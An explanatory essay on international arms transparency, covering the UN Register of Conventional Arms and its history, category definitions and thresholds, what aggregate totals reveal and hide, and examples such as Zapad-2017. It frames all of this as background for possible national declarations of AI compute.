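# Aggregate reporting of military holdings: what arms registers reveal, and whether compute declarations could work the same way

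## What states are asked to declare, and why

Governments keep much about their armed forces secret, but since 1980 they have agreed on several arrangements for telling one another, usually once a year, how much they spend on those forces and how many major weapons they buy, sell and own. Most of these reports, called declarations, consist of totals by category, such as the number of tanks imported from one country in one year, and governments need not name the model. The best-known arrangement is the UN Register of Conventional Arms ("the Register"), which the UN General Assembly set up in December 1991 and to which states first reported in 1993. Conventional arms are weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones. A government could declare its stock of AI chips in much the same way, and the long record of arms declarations shows what other governments can and cannot learn from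 such totals.

Two research institutes also count weapons, independently of what governments declare. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), funded mainly by the Swedish Parliament, keeps a public database of deliveries of major arms since 1950. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), based in London, publishes *The Military Balance*, a yearly estimate of what each country's armed forces own.

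### The League of Nations and the first arms statistics

After the First World War, many governments believed that regulating the arms trade would help keep the peace, and the Covenant of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, gave the League a supervisory role over that trade. The UN Secretary-General's *Study on ways and means of promoting transparency in international transfers* (1991), the expert report that helped prepare for the Register, describes a 1919 convention that would have sent copies of all arms export licences to a central office for publication. Twenty-three states signed it, but the arms-producing countries had decided to ratify only if they all did. The United States stayed out, and the convention never came into force.

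The League made more progress on publishing information about arms than on controlling them. It issued an *Armaments Year-Book* from 1924 to 1938, which summarized each country's forces and equipment, and a separate statistical yearbook of the arms trade from 1925 to 1938. According to *Data for Peace* (Lincove, 2018), many supporters of disarmament believed that such data would build trust and sway both the public and national leaders. The great powers were less enthusiastic. Haakon Ikonomou, a historian of the League's secretariat, quotes a British general who in 1919 wanted any disarmament section to be "merely a post office at Geneva". Two officials on insecure contracts, Liba Hersch and Nahim Sloutzki, did much of the compiling.

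The League kept publishing its yearbooks while the World Disarmament Conference of 1932–34 collapsed and Europe rearmed, but this was a poor test of the idea. The trade yearbook omitted the arms people feared most because it drew on ordinary foreign trade statistics. According to the UN Secretary-General's study, these left out nearly all heavy artillery, tanks, warships and military aircraft.

Since the League's time, states have disagreed about whether to report arms production as well as arms transfers. In 1925 a conference in Geneva considered a draft convention that would have required governments to publish figures on the arms they sold abroad, but not on those they made for themselves. A country without arms factories would have disclosed nearly everything it acquired, while one with large factories would have disclosed only its exports. This difference caused considerable controversy,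 and the convention never took legal effect. The same objection came up again at the UN. Malta proposed a system of publicity for arms transfers in 1965, and Denmark led a proposal for a UN register in 1968, but both failed. In 1976 thirteen countries asked only for a factual study of the arms trade. An amendment then added arms production to the study, and a majority voted to adjourn the debate.

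### Iraq, and the vote of December 1991

The end of the cold war made governments more willing to release military information, and Iraq gave them a reason to do it quickly. Iraq attacked Iran in September 1980, and the war lasted eight years. The Campaign Against Arms Trade's *Arming Saddam* (1991), which draws on SIPRI's figures, puts Iraq's military spending at 6.9% of its gross domestic product in 1979 and 29.1% in 1984, when the British figure was about 5%. In the first half of the 1980s Iraq imported more major weapons than any other country. According to MERIP's *Iraq's Military Power* (1991), Iraq spent two years after the war recovering and buying more weapons, then invaded Kuwait.

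SIPRI's *Arms Watch* (Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf 1993), the first book-length assessment of the Register, says that Iraq's invasion of Kuwait produced an unprecedented consensus that building up advanced conventional weapons can help cause wars. Restraining the trade was much harder. In July 1991 the five permanent members of the Security Council, which had also been the five leading arms exporters for most of the 1980s, began talks on limiting destabilising sales. They could not agree on how to identify such a sale before delivery, or on whether to count orders or deliveries. Their own arms industries, short of domestic work, also wanted exports, so a register was the minimal step still open to them.

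A register probably would not have stopped Iraq. SIPRI had been using public sources to count the deliveries for years, and each supplier knew what it had sold. Governments did lack an official, common set of figures that they could question one another about, but this gap was narrower than the rhetoric of 1991 suggested.

The UN expert study was already under way when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Its first chairman, the Italian ambassador Eugenio Plaja, still thought in 1990 that a general UN register might be difficult to establish, but by July 1991 the group was recommending one. The European Community and Japan then made formal proposals, which several developing states resisted until the text also mentioned weapons that countries own or make for themselves. The revised draft in the UN General Assembly's records lists 28 sponsors, including the Soviet Union, Britain and France, but not the United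 States. *Developing the UN Register* (Chalmers and Greene, 1997) describes a certain American suspicion of the whole project. On 9 December 1991 the General Assembly adopted resolution 46/36 L by 150 votes to none, with the United States in favour. Cuba and Iraq abstained, and 14 members, including China and Syria, did not vote.

### What the Register is for

The UN General Assembly resolution *Transparency in Armaments* (1991) rests on two arguments. The first is that a government that knows little about its neighbour's purchases may assume the worst and arm against a threat that does not exist, and accurate figures would reassure it. The second is that if a state is acquiring far more than it needs for defence, regular figures would let others notice in time to talk or to stop selling. The resolution refers to "excessive and destabilizing" accumulations but sets no threshold for "excessive",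 and it reaffirms every state's right to acquire arms for self-defence.

These two lines of reasoning can conflict, because accurate figures reassure a neighbour only if they show nothing alarming. The UN Secretary-General's experts conceded that information about other states' purchases could in some cases lead a government to buy more arms than it otherwise would have. They answered that even then the figures might prompt diplomacy to correct the imbalance, but a register cannot make governments respond that way.

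### Transfers, holdings and national production

The Register deals with three quantities, and much of the later argument about it turns on keeping them apart.

A transfer is an export or import of weapons between states, whether for cash, on credit, by barter or as a gift. Holdings are the weapons that a state's armed forces possess at a given date. Procurement through national production covers the weapons that a state acquires from its own industry. Transfers and procurement are flows over a year and holdings are a stock, so a simple sum links them:

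holdings at year's end = holdings at year's start + imports + procurement through national production − exports − weapons lost or scrapped

If two neighbouring states each start the year with 1,000 tanks, and one imports 200 while the other builds 200, both finish with 1,200. If they declare only transfers, the first reports 200 tanks and the second files a nil report, which states that it has nothing to report. Both declarations are true, but a reader who doesn't know about the second state's factories will misjudge the balance between the two states.

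The General Assembly asked for data on transfers more firmly than for data on holdings and national production. Under the annex to the resolution, states "are requested" to provide data on transfers every year, and "are invited" to provide available background information on holdings and national production. Reporting is voluntary, so neither verb creates a legal duty, but the difference matters in practice because a government that omits its holdings has only declined an invitation, not ignored a request. The UN published the transfer data from the first year, while the resolution provided only that member states could consult the background information on request. The UN published both together only after a group of government experts recommended it in 1997.

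The lower rank of holdings and national production was supposed to be temporary. The resolution invites states to report them "pending the expansion of the Register" and calls for a plan to include them early. According to Chalmers and Greene, the expert groups of 1994 and 1997 both failed to agree on that step. It has still not happened. *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (Wezeman, George and Wezeman, 2024) reports that the UN continues to invite this information only from states "in a position to do so". The developing states that fought for a broader register in 1991 got their point into the text, but the asymmetry between states that buy arms and states that make them remains.

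For all three quantities the Register uses the same seven categories of weapon:

1. battle tanks
2. armoured combat vehicles
3. large-calibre artillery systems
4. combat aircraft
5. attack helicopters
6. warships
7. missiles and missile launchers

The fourth and fifth now include armed drones. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which runs the Register, describes the present scope as "7+1" because the Register also requests data on small arms and light weapons, such as rifles and portable missile launchers. Each category has a technical definition, often with a minimum weight, calibre or range. The original categories were chosen because armies need these weapons for surprise attack and large offensives, and because the weapons are fairly easy to identify and record. Laurance and colleagues cite Hendrik Wagenmakers, the diplomat who chaired the panel that worked out the Register's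 procedures, for both reasons. The Register leaves out spare parts and upgrade kits, which can add a good deal to a country's strength but are hard to monitor.

### Declaring is neither limiting nor verifying

A confidence-building measure is meant to reduce fear and misjudgement between states without limiting their weapons. An arms limit, such as the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, caps them. That treaty set caps on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and states above the caps had to destroy or convert the surplus. The first five categories of the Register closely resemble the treaty's list, but the Register sets no caps. A state could import five thousand tanks in one year and comply fully by reporting the number. This helps to explain the 150 votes. According to the UN Secretary-General's study, confidence-building measures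 are generally easier to agree on than limits, and they do not in themselves change any state's military strength.

Verification means checking a declaration with evidence that the declaring state does not control, such as an inspector's visit or a satellite photograph. The Register has no inspectors, but Laurance and colleagues emphasise a partial substitute. Exporter and importer should both report the same deal, so a government that conceals a purchase may find that the seller has declared it. No second party reports on holdings or national production, so the more of its weapons a state makes at home, the less its neighbours can check through the Register. Adam Daniel Rotfeld, SIPRI's director at the time, thought outright falsification unlikely, but he expected governments to present their data in whatever way suited their policies and the major powers to go on relying on their own intelligence.

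### The other instruments

The Register is one of six arrangements that differ in what they cover, how binding they are and who sees the declarations. Some are legally binding treaties, while others are "politically binding", meaning that governments have promised one another to comply but have not taken on an obligation under international law.

The UN Report on Military Expenditures ("the UN spending report") is the oldest of these reporting systems. The U.S. Department of State's *United Nations Instrument for Reporting Military Expenditures* (2002) dates it to a General Assembly resolution of 12 December 1980, which recommended that every member report its military spending each year. At the time, the Assembly saw reporting as a first step towards agreed cuts in military budgets. The cuts never happened, but the voluntary report continues, and the UN publishes the figures.

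The Vienna Document is a politically binding agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States, Canada and Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), these states exchange data on their forces and major weapons every year, give advance notice of large exercises, and allow visits by other states to check the data. Governments share the data with each other but do not publish it.

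The same states adopted a second exchange when their organisation was still called the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). The CSCE's *Global Exchange of Military Information* (1994) covers their major weapons and personnel worldwide. It too is politically binding, and the information is shared only among the participating governments, but its text rules out "limitations, constraints or verification".

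The Inter-American Convention of 1999 legally binds the states of the Americas that have joined it. They must report their weapons imports and exports to the Organization of American States every year and notify it of new acquisitions, including those from their own industry. The Register, by contrast, only invites states to report what they acquire from their own industry.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires its parties to report their arms exports and imports every year. Wezeman and colleagues note that the treaty's reporting format derives from the Register's, and a party can ask the UN to use one report for both. Each report is public unless the party filing it chooses to let only other parties read it.

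| Instrument | Agreed | What states declare | Binding? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Register | 1991 | Transfers; by invitation, holdings and national production | No | Anyone |
| UN spending report | 1980 | Military spending | No | Anyone |
| Vienna Document | 1990, current version 2011 | Forces, major weapons, large exercises | Politically | OSCE governments |
| Global Exchange | 1994 | Major weapons and personnel worldwide | Politically | OSCE governments |
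| Inter-American Convention | 1999 | Transfers and new acquisitions, including national production | Legally, for parties | The Organization of American States, which circulates it to members |
| Arms Trade Treaty reports | 2013 | Transfers | Legally, for parties | Anyone, unless the party restricts the report |

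## What a category total tells and what it hides

The least a state can send to the Register is a set of aggregate figures, which are totals that do not show the types, units or programmes that make them up. Wezeman and colleagues, in their study of South East Asia, give the example of a state that imports 10 tanks of type A and 15 of type B from the same supplier. The state may list the types separately, but it meets the request in full by reporting 25 tanks from that supplier. If the type B tanks had come from another country, it would have had to report 10 from one and 15 from the other. The minimum transfer figure therefore shows the trading partner but not the type. Holdings and national production have no trading partner, so the minimum figure is just the number of weapons in a category.

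A reader who sees only "25" cannot work back to 10 and 15. With two types there are 26 ways to reach that total, from no type A tanks at all to nothing else. More generally, N weapons drawn from k possible types can combine in

(N + k − 1)! / (N! × (k − 1)!)

ways, which for 25 tanks and five types comes to 23,751. This would hardly matter if the types were much alike, because most of those combinations would then be about equally strong. It matters when the types differ greatly, because the sum counts every item as one, whatever it can do. (A military spending total weights items by price instead, and a national total of AI computing power would weight chips by speed.)

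### Eight warships

Warships differ more than tanks do. The United States reported acquiring eight warships through national production in 2017, without giving their types. *Transparency in Arms Procurement* (Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman, 2020) identifies the ships from American government sources. They included a lightly armed 260-tonne vessel for patrolling the US coast and a 100,000-tonne aircraft carrier that operates worldwide. The total counts each as one warship, although the carrier is nearly 400 times as heavy.

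Governments that report the same number of warships can have very different fleets. Wezeman (2003), in *The Future of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms*, points out that a reported "warship" might be a 750-tonne landing ship or a 45,000-tonne aircraft carrier. A government with eight of those landing ships would report eight warships, and so would a government with seven of them and a carrier. The first fleet displaces 6,000 tonnes and can put troops on a nearby coast. The second displaces 50,250 tonnes and can also send aircraft against countries that the landing ships could never reach. Tonnage is only a rough guide to strength, since a small submarine can sink a large ship, but a neighbour would want to know which fleet it faced.

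Outside knowledge helps readers work out what a total includes. Nobody would take the American figure to mean eight aircraft carriers, because no country builds that many in a year. The US Navy also lists its ships and their commissioning dates on its website, so anyone who looked there could identify the ships behind the total.

American planners use breakdowns by type as well as totals. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Force Structure and Shipbuilding Plans* (2018) reports that the Navy raised its target from 308 ships to 355 by adding 18 attack submarines, 16 cruisers and destroyers, four amphibious ships, one aircraft carrier, and eight support and command vessels. A member of Congress who knew only that the target had risen by 47 could not have judged the plan's cost or purpose. A foreign government with no source besides the Register has the same problem.

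Some countries publish little else that would help readers interpret a total. According to the 2020 survey by Wezeman and colleagues, China reports its transfers to the Register but not its holdings or national production, and it does not regularly publish comprehensive documents that would fill the gap. If it began to report national production at the minimum level, a line reading "eight warships" might be most of the official information available to foreign readers.

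### How often states add detail

Governments may give the Register more than a category total. The form for transfers has columns for descriptions and remarks, where a state can note that weapons are second-hand or meant for the police. The UN General Assembly's *Continuing operation of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (2016) records that an expert group was encouraging states to use the remarks column as early as 1997. A 2022 General Assembly resolution let states report holdings and national production using a reference form "or any other method they deem appropriate". UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), which requests data for 2025, offers an online tool or standardized forms for the same purpose.

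Many governments add detail to their totals. Eighteen states reported their holdings for 2018, and Wezeman and colleagues found that 12 of them described the weapons. Eight of the 12 were European, and the others were Argentina, Australia, Canada and Japan. The remaining six gave only the number of weapons in each category.

The 2020 survey also compares 14 countries, most of them in conflicts or in tense regions. Only Germany and Japan had reported transfers, holdings and national production every year and had also filed the UN spending report every year on its detailed standard form. Germany describes every type of weapon in its reports on transfers and procurement. Japan is slightly less open, because it leaves out missiles on grounds of national security. The United States has reported all three to the Register from the start, but it stopped filing the spending report after the one for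 2015. It describes most of the weapons it transfers, but for holdings and national production it gives only the number in each category. France's reports vary from year to year. The one for 2016 named the weapons France transferred, but the one for 2017 did not.

The United States seems more likely to report bare totals out of habit, or a lack of interest in the form, than out of secrecy. Its published budget documents give the exact number of each major weapon for which it has requested money, and Wezeman and colleagues think it could expand its reports to the Register "with relative ease". Other governments therefore cannot treat a bare total as a sign that a state has something to hide.

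States that buy their weapons abroad can be more forthcoming than states that make them. Nine South East Asian states have at some point reported actual imports or exports, and all nine have used the description column. Wezeman and colleagues found a description in every South East Asian import report for 1995 onwards.

### What a true total leaves out

Even an accurate total doesn't show how old the weapons are. A tank from the 1960s and a new one each add one to the figure. Using SIPRI's database and other public sources, Wezeman identified at least 85 of the 192 import and export entries that states filed for 2001 as second-hand equipment. Some deals appear twice in the 192 because both buyer and seller reported them. Only one entry, from Jordan, described the weapons as used, and two described them as new. For nearly all of these deals, someone reading only the Register could not have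 told modern weapons from cheap surplus.

Category totals also omit location and readiness. Five hundred tanks with trained crews near a border pose a more immediate threat than the same tanks in distant storage, which may pose none for months. Finland and Sweden sent the UN data on where their forces were deployed in 1993, but they were already exchanging these data with other European governments, and few states have followed them. Totals do not show whether an army has artillery shells for three days or three months, or whether a country has the tankers to refuel its combat aircraft in flight, which can greatly extend their range.

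Wezeman rated kinds of data by whether confidence-building between states needs them. Wezeman rated bare numbers as useful but not necessary, and rated deployment, military doctrine, ammunition, and numbers with model names as needed. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, not a finding about how governments react to reports, but they fit the examples above. They also imply that a state could fully answer the Register's minimum request and still leave out most of what its neighbours want to know.

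An import total has a further gap, because it does not show how many weapons left service in the meantime. In the early 1990s Greece reported importing 897 tanks and Turkey 966, the largest tank transfers in the Register's first decade. Wezeman set these figures beside the IISS's estimates of what the two armies owned:

| | Tanks imported, as reported | Tanks owned, 1991 | Tanks owned, 1996 | Change |
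|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 897 | 1,879 | 1,735 | −144 |
| Turkey | 966 | 3,783 | 4,280 | +497 |

If both sets of figures are right, Greece must have disposed of at least 1,041 tanks, and Turkey of at least 469. Someone in Athens who read only Turkey's import figure would have thought Turkey's build-up was about twice its real size. Someone in Ankara who read only Greece's import figure would have thought the Greek tank force was growing when it was shrinking. If both governments had declared their total holdings every year, they would have corrected both mistakes without having to name any tank types.

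### The case for coarse totals

Supporters of reporting by category can fairly reply that a bare total from many governments is more useful than a detailed breakdown from a few. A total is not much easier to compile, since an official who writes "25" normally has a list showing 10 and 15. The saving probably comes later, when other departments have to agree to release the information. South East Asian officials told Wezeman and colleagues that reporting is already cumbersome because several agencies must coordinate, and every extra detail gives one of them something to object to.

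Totals also protect technical secrets. Major weapons are hard to hide, so official data on them do not, according to Wezeman, seriously compromise secrecy. A category total reveals even less, and nothing about a missile's accuracy or a tank's armour. This protection matters little for traded weapons, since their numbers and types seldom stay secret for long, but more for weapons that a state develops and builds at home, because no foreign supplier knows the details.

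The strongest point in favour of totals is that they come from governments. Public sources often contain more detail, but a government can dismiss a newspaper report or a research institute's estimate more easily than its own figure. Wezeman and colleagues therefore consider official data, even when it is incomplete, a more solid basis for talks between states. In its first ten years the Register also revealed information on Angola's imports and China's exports, which other sources had covered poorly. Totals can supply quantities that other evidence lacks. A photograph of a parade may show that a country has bought a certain tank, but it rarely shows how many. SIPRI itself relies on the Register for the numbers and delivery years of some transfers.

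A series of totals can also show a large change, and the early warning that UNODA hopes for depends on this. If a country declares 300 tanks every year for a decade and then declares 900, its neighbours hardly need to know the models to start asking questions. But the totals don't explain the increase. In the 1980s, Iraq's suppliers and several Gulf governments saw arms deliveries to Iraq as stabilising, because they strengthened it against revolutionary Iran. According to Wezeman, Kuwait, which Iraq later invaded, also took this view. More detailed figures would not have changed that view, because the mistake was about what Iraq would do with the weapons.

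Finally, a total puts a government on record, so later evidence can contradict it. But a false total is much harder to expose than a false list of types. Suppose a state declares 25 tanks, and a rival's satellite photographs show 12 of type A at one base. The photographs don't contradict the declaration, because 12 is less than 25. To refute it, the rival must find at least 26 tanks or show convincingly that there are fewer than 25, and either task requires a nearly complete count. If the state had declared 10 of type A and 15 of type B, the same photographs would have refuted the declaration.

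### Equal totals and flat totals

A category total can hide large differences in quality. Suppose two rival states each declare 1,000 tanks. The first has 900 modern tanks and 100 old ones, and the second has 100 modern tanks and 900 old ones. If one modern tank is worth three old ones, the first force is worth 2,800 old tanks and the second 1,200, although both states declared the same number.

The totals are still of some use to both sides. If each government believes the other's figure, it knows that the opposing force is worth between 1,000 and 3,000 old tanks. Without the declaration, it would have no official upper limit. But a cautious government plans for the worst, so the state with the modern tanks would prepare for an opponent worth 3,000 old tanks when the real figure is 1,200. A list of types would remove this error.

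Unequal totals can mislead in the opposite direction. During the cold war, the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had far more tanks and artillery than NATO. Wezeman writes that NATO generally believed its better weapons, more effective organisation and defensive position offset the difference. A reader with only the totals would have thought the imbalance much worse than NATO did.

In the other case, a state modernises. It starts with 1,000 old tanks, and each year for five years it scraps 200 of them and brings in 200 modern ones. It truthfully declares 1,000 tanks every year, although by the end, on the same assumption as before, its force has tripled in strength.

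A state that replaces 200 old tanks a year with 200 new ones reports the same total each year, so readers can detect the replacement only from its other declarations. If the state imports the new tanks and reports them, a reader who sees 200 arrivals a year and no growth in holdings can work out that 200 tanks are leaving, and can guess why. If it builds them at home and declares only its holdings and transfers, its figures look the same as those of a state that has replaced nothing. If it keeps its old tanks and fits them with new guns and sights, it will report no change even if it declares holdings, transfers and domestic procurement, because the Register does not count upgrade kits.

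## How category definitions and size limits decide what is counted

A category total also depends on how the category is defined. The Register counts an armoured vehicle as a battle tank only if it weighs at least 16.5 tonnes empty and has a high-velocity gun of at least 75 millimetres. If a state imports fifty 15-tonne vehicles with the same gun, it reports them under armoured combat vehicles, and the battle tank total does not change. Unarmed transport aircraft fit none of the Register's categories, so a state that imports fifty of them does not report them.

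The current limits in the table come from the 2016 expert group's report to the UN General Assembly and, for helicopter-type drones, from UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems*.

| Category | What counts | Changes since the first reports |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | At least 16.5 tonnes empty, with a gun of at least 75 mm | None |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Carries at least four infantry soldiers, or has a weapon of at least 12.5 mm or a missile launcher | None |
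| Large-calibre artillery | At least 75 mm, firing mainly at targets out of the crew's sight | Limit was 100 mm until the 2003 review |
| Combat aircraft and armed drones | Fixed-wing aircraft designed, equipped or modified to attack targets | Drones named in the 2016 review |
| Attack helicopters and armed rotary-wing drones | The same purpose, plus a built-in fire-control and aiming system | Drones named in the 2022 review |
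| Warships | At least 500 tonnes, or smaller with missiles or torpedoes that reach 25 km | Limit was 750 tonnes until the 2006 review |
| Missiles and launchers | Range of at least 25 km, excluding ground-to-air missiles; also portable air-defence missiles | Portable missiles added in the 2003 review |

A group of government experts reviews the definitions about every three years. Each group decides by consensus, so one member can block a change. The reviews of 1994, 1997 and 2000 did not change any of the limits.

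### Why the lines are where they are

Several of the original limits match the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which also used 16.5 tonnes and 75 millimetres for tanks and 100 millimetres for artillery. European armies therefore already had to sort their equipment this way. The tank limit has lasted because new designs have given little reason to change it. The 2003 expert group told the UN General Assembly that some new tanks were getting heavier and others were using new technology to get lighter, but none were falling below 16.5 tonnes. When someone proposed dropping the weight limit in 2016, the experts noted that lighter tanks already counted as armoured combat vehicles.

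The 12.5 mm limit for armoured vehicles is just below 12.7 mm, a common calibre for heavy machine guns. An armoured scout car with one of these guns therefore counts, but one with a rifle-calibre machine gun counts only if it can carry four infantry soldiers.

The original artillery limit of 100 mm suited Europe better than Africa. It left out the 81 mm and 82 mm mortars that armies and rebels had used widely in recent African wars, so the 2003 group lowered it to 75 mm. Some experts wanted to go down to 35 mm, but that would have made artillery harder to distinguish from light weapons. The 35 mm proposal failed again in 2016, as did one for 50 mm.

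Lowering the size limit also means that totals from before and after the change can't be compared directly. Suppose an army owns 200 guns of 122 mm and 300 mortars of 82 mm. Under the old limit it declares 200 artillery pieces, and under the new one it declares 500, although it has acquired nothing. A neighbour who compares the two years without checking the definitions will see what looks like a large build-up.

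Experts argued for longer about warships. In 2003 they discussed lowering the limit for surface ships from 750 tonnes to 400 or 150, and the limit for submarines to 50, which would have included midget submarines. Others questioned whether vessels that small were offensive or destabilising. The 2006 group settled on 500 tonnes, and a proposal for 150 tonnes failed in 2016. The definition's clause on weapons partly makes up for the small vessels this limit leaves out. A 200-tonne boat counts if its missiles reach 25 km, because it can threaten much larger ships.

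The Register includes portable air-defence missiles, which one soldier can fire from the shoulder, because governments feared that terrorists would get hold of them. These missiles have a range of far less than 25 km, and the Register otherwise leaves out ground-to-air missiles. The 2003 group that added them insisted that this was an exception. States report missiles supplied with a launcher and launchers supplied alone, but they need not report extra missiles supplied without a launcher, so an army that already has 100 launchers can import 1,000 more missiles for them without reporting any.

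### Small arms as "seven plus one"

Rifles, machine guns and light mortars kill many people in civil wars, but a surprise invasion would not rely mainly on them. The 2003 group invited governments to report transfers of these weapons as background information, and the 2006 group provided an optional form. Whether to make them an eighth category remained in dispute.

The 2016 group's report to the UN General Assembly gives the arguments for and against adding an eighth category that would include rifles. Supporters said it might persuade more governments to report in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, where rifles that leak into the illegal trade are a more pressing danger than a neighbour's tanks. Opponents said it would add work and undermine the idea that the Register covers weapons "indispensable to offensive operations". It would also make nil reports rarer, because a country that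 imports 500 army rifles and no heavy weapons can file a nil report on seven categories but not on eight. The UN asked all its members for their views, but only five states and the European Union replied between 2013 and 2015.

The experts compromised on a trial of "seven plus one", in which states report small arms on a separate form alongside the seven categories. The 2022 group agreed on a description of these weapons. UNODA's current list includes mortars of less than 75 mm, so the Register now covers mortars of every calibre. But a state can still take part by reporting only the original seven categories, according to UNODA's *El comercio de armas notificado en el mundo* (2023), its guide for the officials who compile the reports.

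### What stays outside

The Register still leaves out much of what makes an attack possible. The 2016 group considered adding aircraft for refuelling, airdrops, reconnaissance and command, as well as troop-carrying helicopters, armoured recovery vehicles, bridge-layers and ground-to-air missiles. It adopted none of these proposals and passed them on to the next group. Radars and unarmed surveillance drones don't fit any of the seven definitions either. An aircraft built only for reconnaissance isn't counted, even though a reconnaissance version of a fighter is.

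Supporters of these additions talk of "force multipliers", which make existing weapons more effective, and "force projection", which lets a state use them farther from home. A tanker aircraft, for example, does both without carrying a weapon. The 2003 experts could not agree whether such systems belonged in the Register, partly because their countries had different military doctrines and levels of technology.

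Air defence is the largest omission. Ground-to-air missiles can support an attack, although the usual argument for leaving them out is that shooting down attacking aircraft is defensive. In October 1973, Egypt's army attacked across the Suez Canal under the protection of ground-to-air missiles, which kept Israeli aircraft away from the crossings. Under today's definitions, the Register would include Egypt's imports of the tanks that crossed, but not of the larger missiles that protected them.

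The omission also affected an arms embargo outside the Register. In 2010 the UN Security Council banned sales of major weapons to Iran in resolution 1929, which took its list of weapons from the Register's categories. Russia had a contract to sell Iran the S-300, a long-range air-defence system, and Russian officials at first said that the resolution did not cover it. President Dmitry Medvedev later stopped the sale by decree.

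Some governments are wary of any change to the Register because it has been used to define arms embargoes. One delegation gave this as a reason for scepticism about widening the Register, according to a United Nations transcript of the 2025 debate in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The experts of 2016 knew of only two cases in which the Register had been used this way. The worry still has some basis, because a change meant to make voluntary reports fuller could also lengthen the list of weapons that a later embargo forbids.

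### Where drones fit

The experts began discussing armed drones in 2006. The 2013 group recommended that states report them under the existing categories for combat aircraft and attack helicopters. In 2016 the experts wrote fixed-wing armed drones into the definition of combat aircraft and gave them their own row on the form to distinguish them from crewed jets. The 2022 group added rotary-wing drones. Its chair, Muanpuii Saiawi of India, told the United Nations' *First Committee 16th meeting* (2022) that it takes time to turn experts' proposals into recommendations that everyone accepts. She thought further amendments might reach the committee in 2025. UNODA's published list still has the seven headings of 2022, plus small arms.

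Neither definition of an armed drone has a minimum weight or range. A drone that weighs several tonnes and fires guided missiles counts as one, and so does a hand-launched model aircraft adapted to drop a grenade. If governments followed the wording closely, imports of cheap drones would soon make up most of the total.

Many small attack drones are quadcopters. Because they have rotors, they count only if they also have "an integrated fire control and aiming system". A pilot who steers an explosive charge into a vehicle while watching through the drone's camera is certainly aiming, but two honest officials could disagree about whether the camera amounts to an integrated aiming system.

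Loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it, are harder to place. UNODA describes them as systems that are themselves the weapon, but doesn't assign them to a category. Those that can fly at least 25 km seem to belong with missiles, because that category includes remotely piloted vehicles with the characteristics of a missile. Iran's Shahed-136, which can fly well over 1,000 km, fits easily. A fixed-wing model with a range of 15 km is too short-ranged for the missile category, and counts as an armed drone only if a drone that destroys itself is "employing" a weapon. Governments could interpret that word differently, so one might report 500 of these drones and another none.

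Transfer figures can omit commercial drones that are armed after import. If an army imports 10,000 camera drones and its own workshops attach the explosives, no armed drone has crossed a border. The armed drones might still appear in the army's reported holdings if its government declares them, since the definitions include aircraft "modified" to attack targets.

### Ambiguity, omissions and evasion

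A weapon may be missing from a declaration because a definition is unclear, because it falls outside the Register's intended scope, or because the state is trying to hide it. Other governments often cannot tell which reason applies, although only concealment should reduce their trust in the reporting state.

Jet trainers are a likely source of honest disagreement. The Register excludes basic training aircraft unless they are designed, equipped or modified to attack targets. A seller may regard a jet with fittings for bombs as a trainer, while the buyer reports it as a combat aircraft. Wezeman and colleagues think loose definitions probably explain some of the differences between exporters' and importers' reports. They don't consider this a serious problem, because the Register sets no legal standard and a state in doubt can always report more. The United States seems to have done so in 2017,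 when it included the lightly armed 260-tonne patrol vessel among its eight warships. A strict reading would have excluded that vessel unless it had missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 km.

Reporting more is good advice for officials, but it doesn't help readers detect cheating. The more often honest governments classify the same aircraft differently, the weaker a mismatch between the buyer's and seller's reports is as evidence of cheating.

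An omission is simpler when the drafters chose it. A government that imports long-range air-defence missiles and leaves them out of its report has followed the Register's rules, so critics can fairly blame the definition but cannot accuse the government of hiding the imports.

States can evade a limit by designing or describing something so that it falls below the size at which it counts. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the total tonnage of destroyers but exempted warships of up to 600 tons, so Japan designed torpedo boats below that size and loaded them with heavy weapons. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, was so top-heavy that it capsized in a storm in 1934.

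The Register gives states no comparable reason to redesign a ship, because it sets no limits. A government that wants to keep a purchase quiet can leave it out or file no report, which is far easier than building a 490-tonne warship to stay under the threshold. States have more reason to stay below a threshold when crossing it creates obligations, as it does under the Vienna Document. A state must give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops, and must invite observers if the exercise reaches 13,000 troops, 300 tanks or 250 artillery pieces.

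### Zapad-2017

In September 2017 Russia and Belarus held a large joint exercise called Zapad. Russia's defence ministry announced 12,700 troops, of whom 7,200 were Belarusian and 5,500 Russian, with about 250 tanks and up to 200 artillery pieces. Every figure was below the level at which observers must be invited, and the troop total was only 300 below it.

A week before the exercise began, Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, said more than 100,000 troops would take part. Russia's defence ministry rejected this and said the number would stay below 13,000. In October NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said the exercise had been larger than Russia had announced.

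Von der Leyen's figure is about eight times Russia's, far too large a gap to be a counting error. Much of the gap comes from what each side counted as part of the exercise. The Vienna Document counts troops engaged in the same activity "under a single operational command". Other Russian forces, including the Northern Fleet, trained in the same weeks. Russia treated their drills as separate, while NATO governments saw them as parts of one large rehearsal. On Russia's reading, a state could put 60,000 troops in the field at once without having to invite observers, by dividing them into five exercises of 12,000 under separate commands.

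Some facts favour Russia and Belarus. Belarus voluntarily invited observers from seven countries, though on its own terms, and von der Leyen's figure was a forecast, not a count. But the figures declared for the next Zapad, in 2021, followed a similar pattern. Belarus put the part on its territory at 12,800 troops, just under the threshold, while Russia put the whole exercise at about 200,000, more than fifteen times as many.

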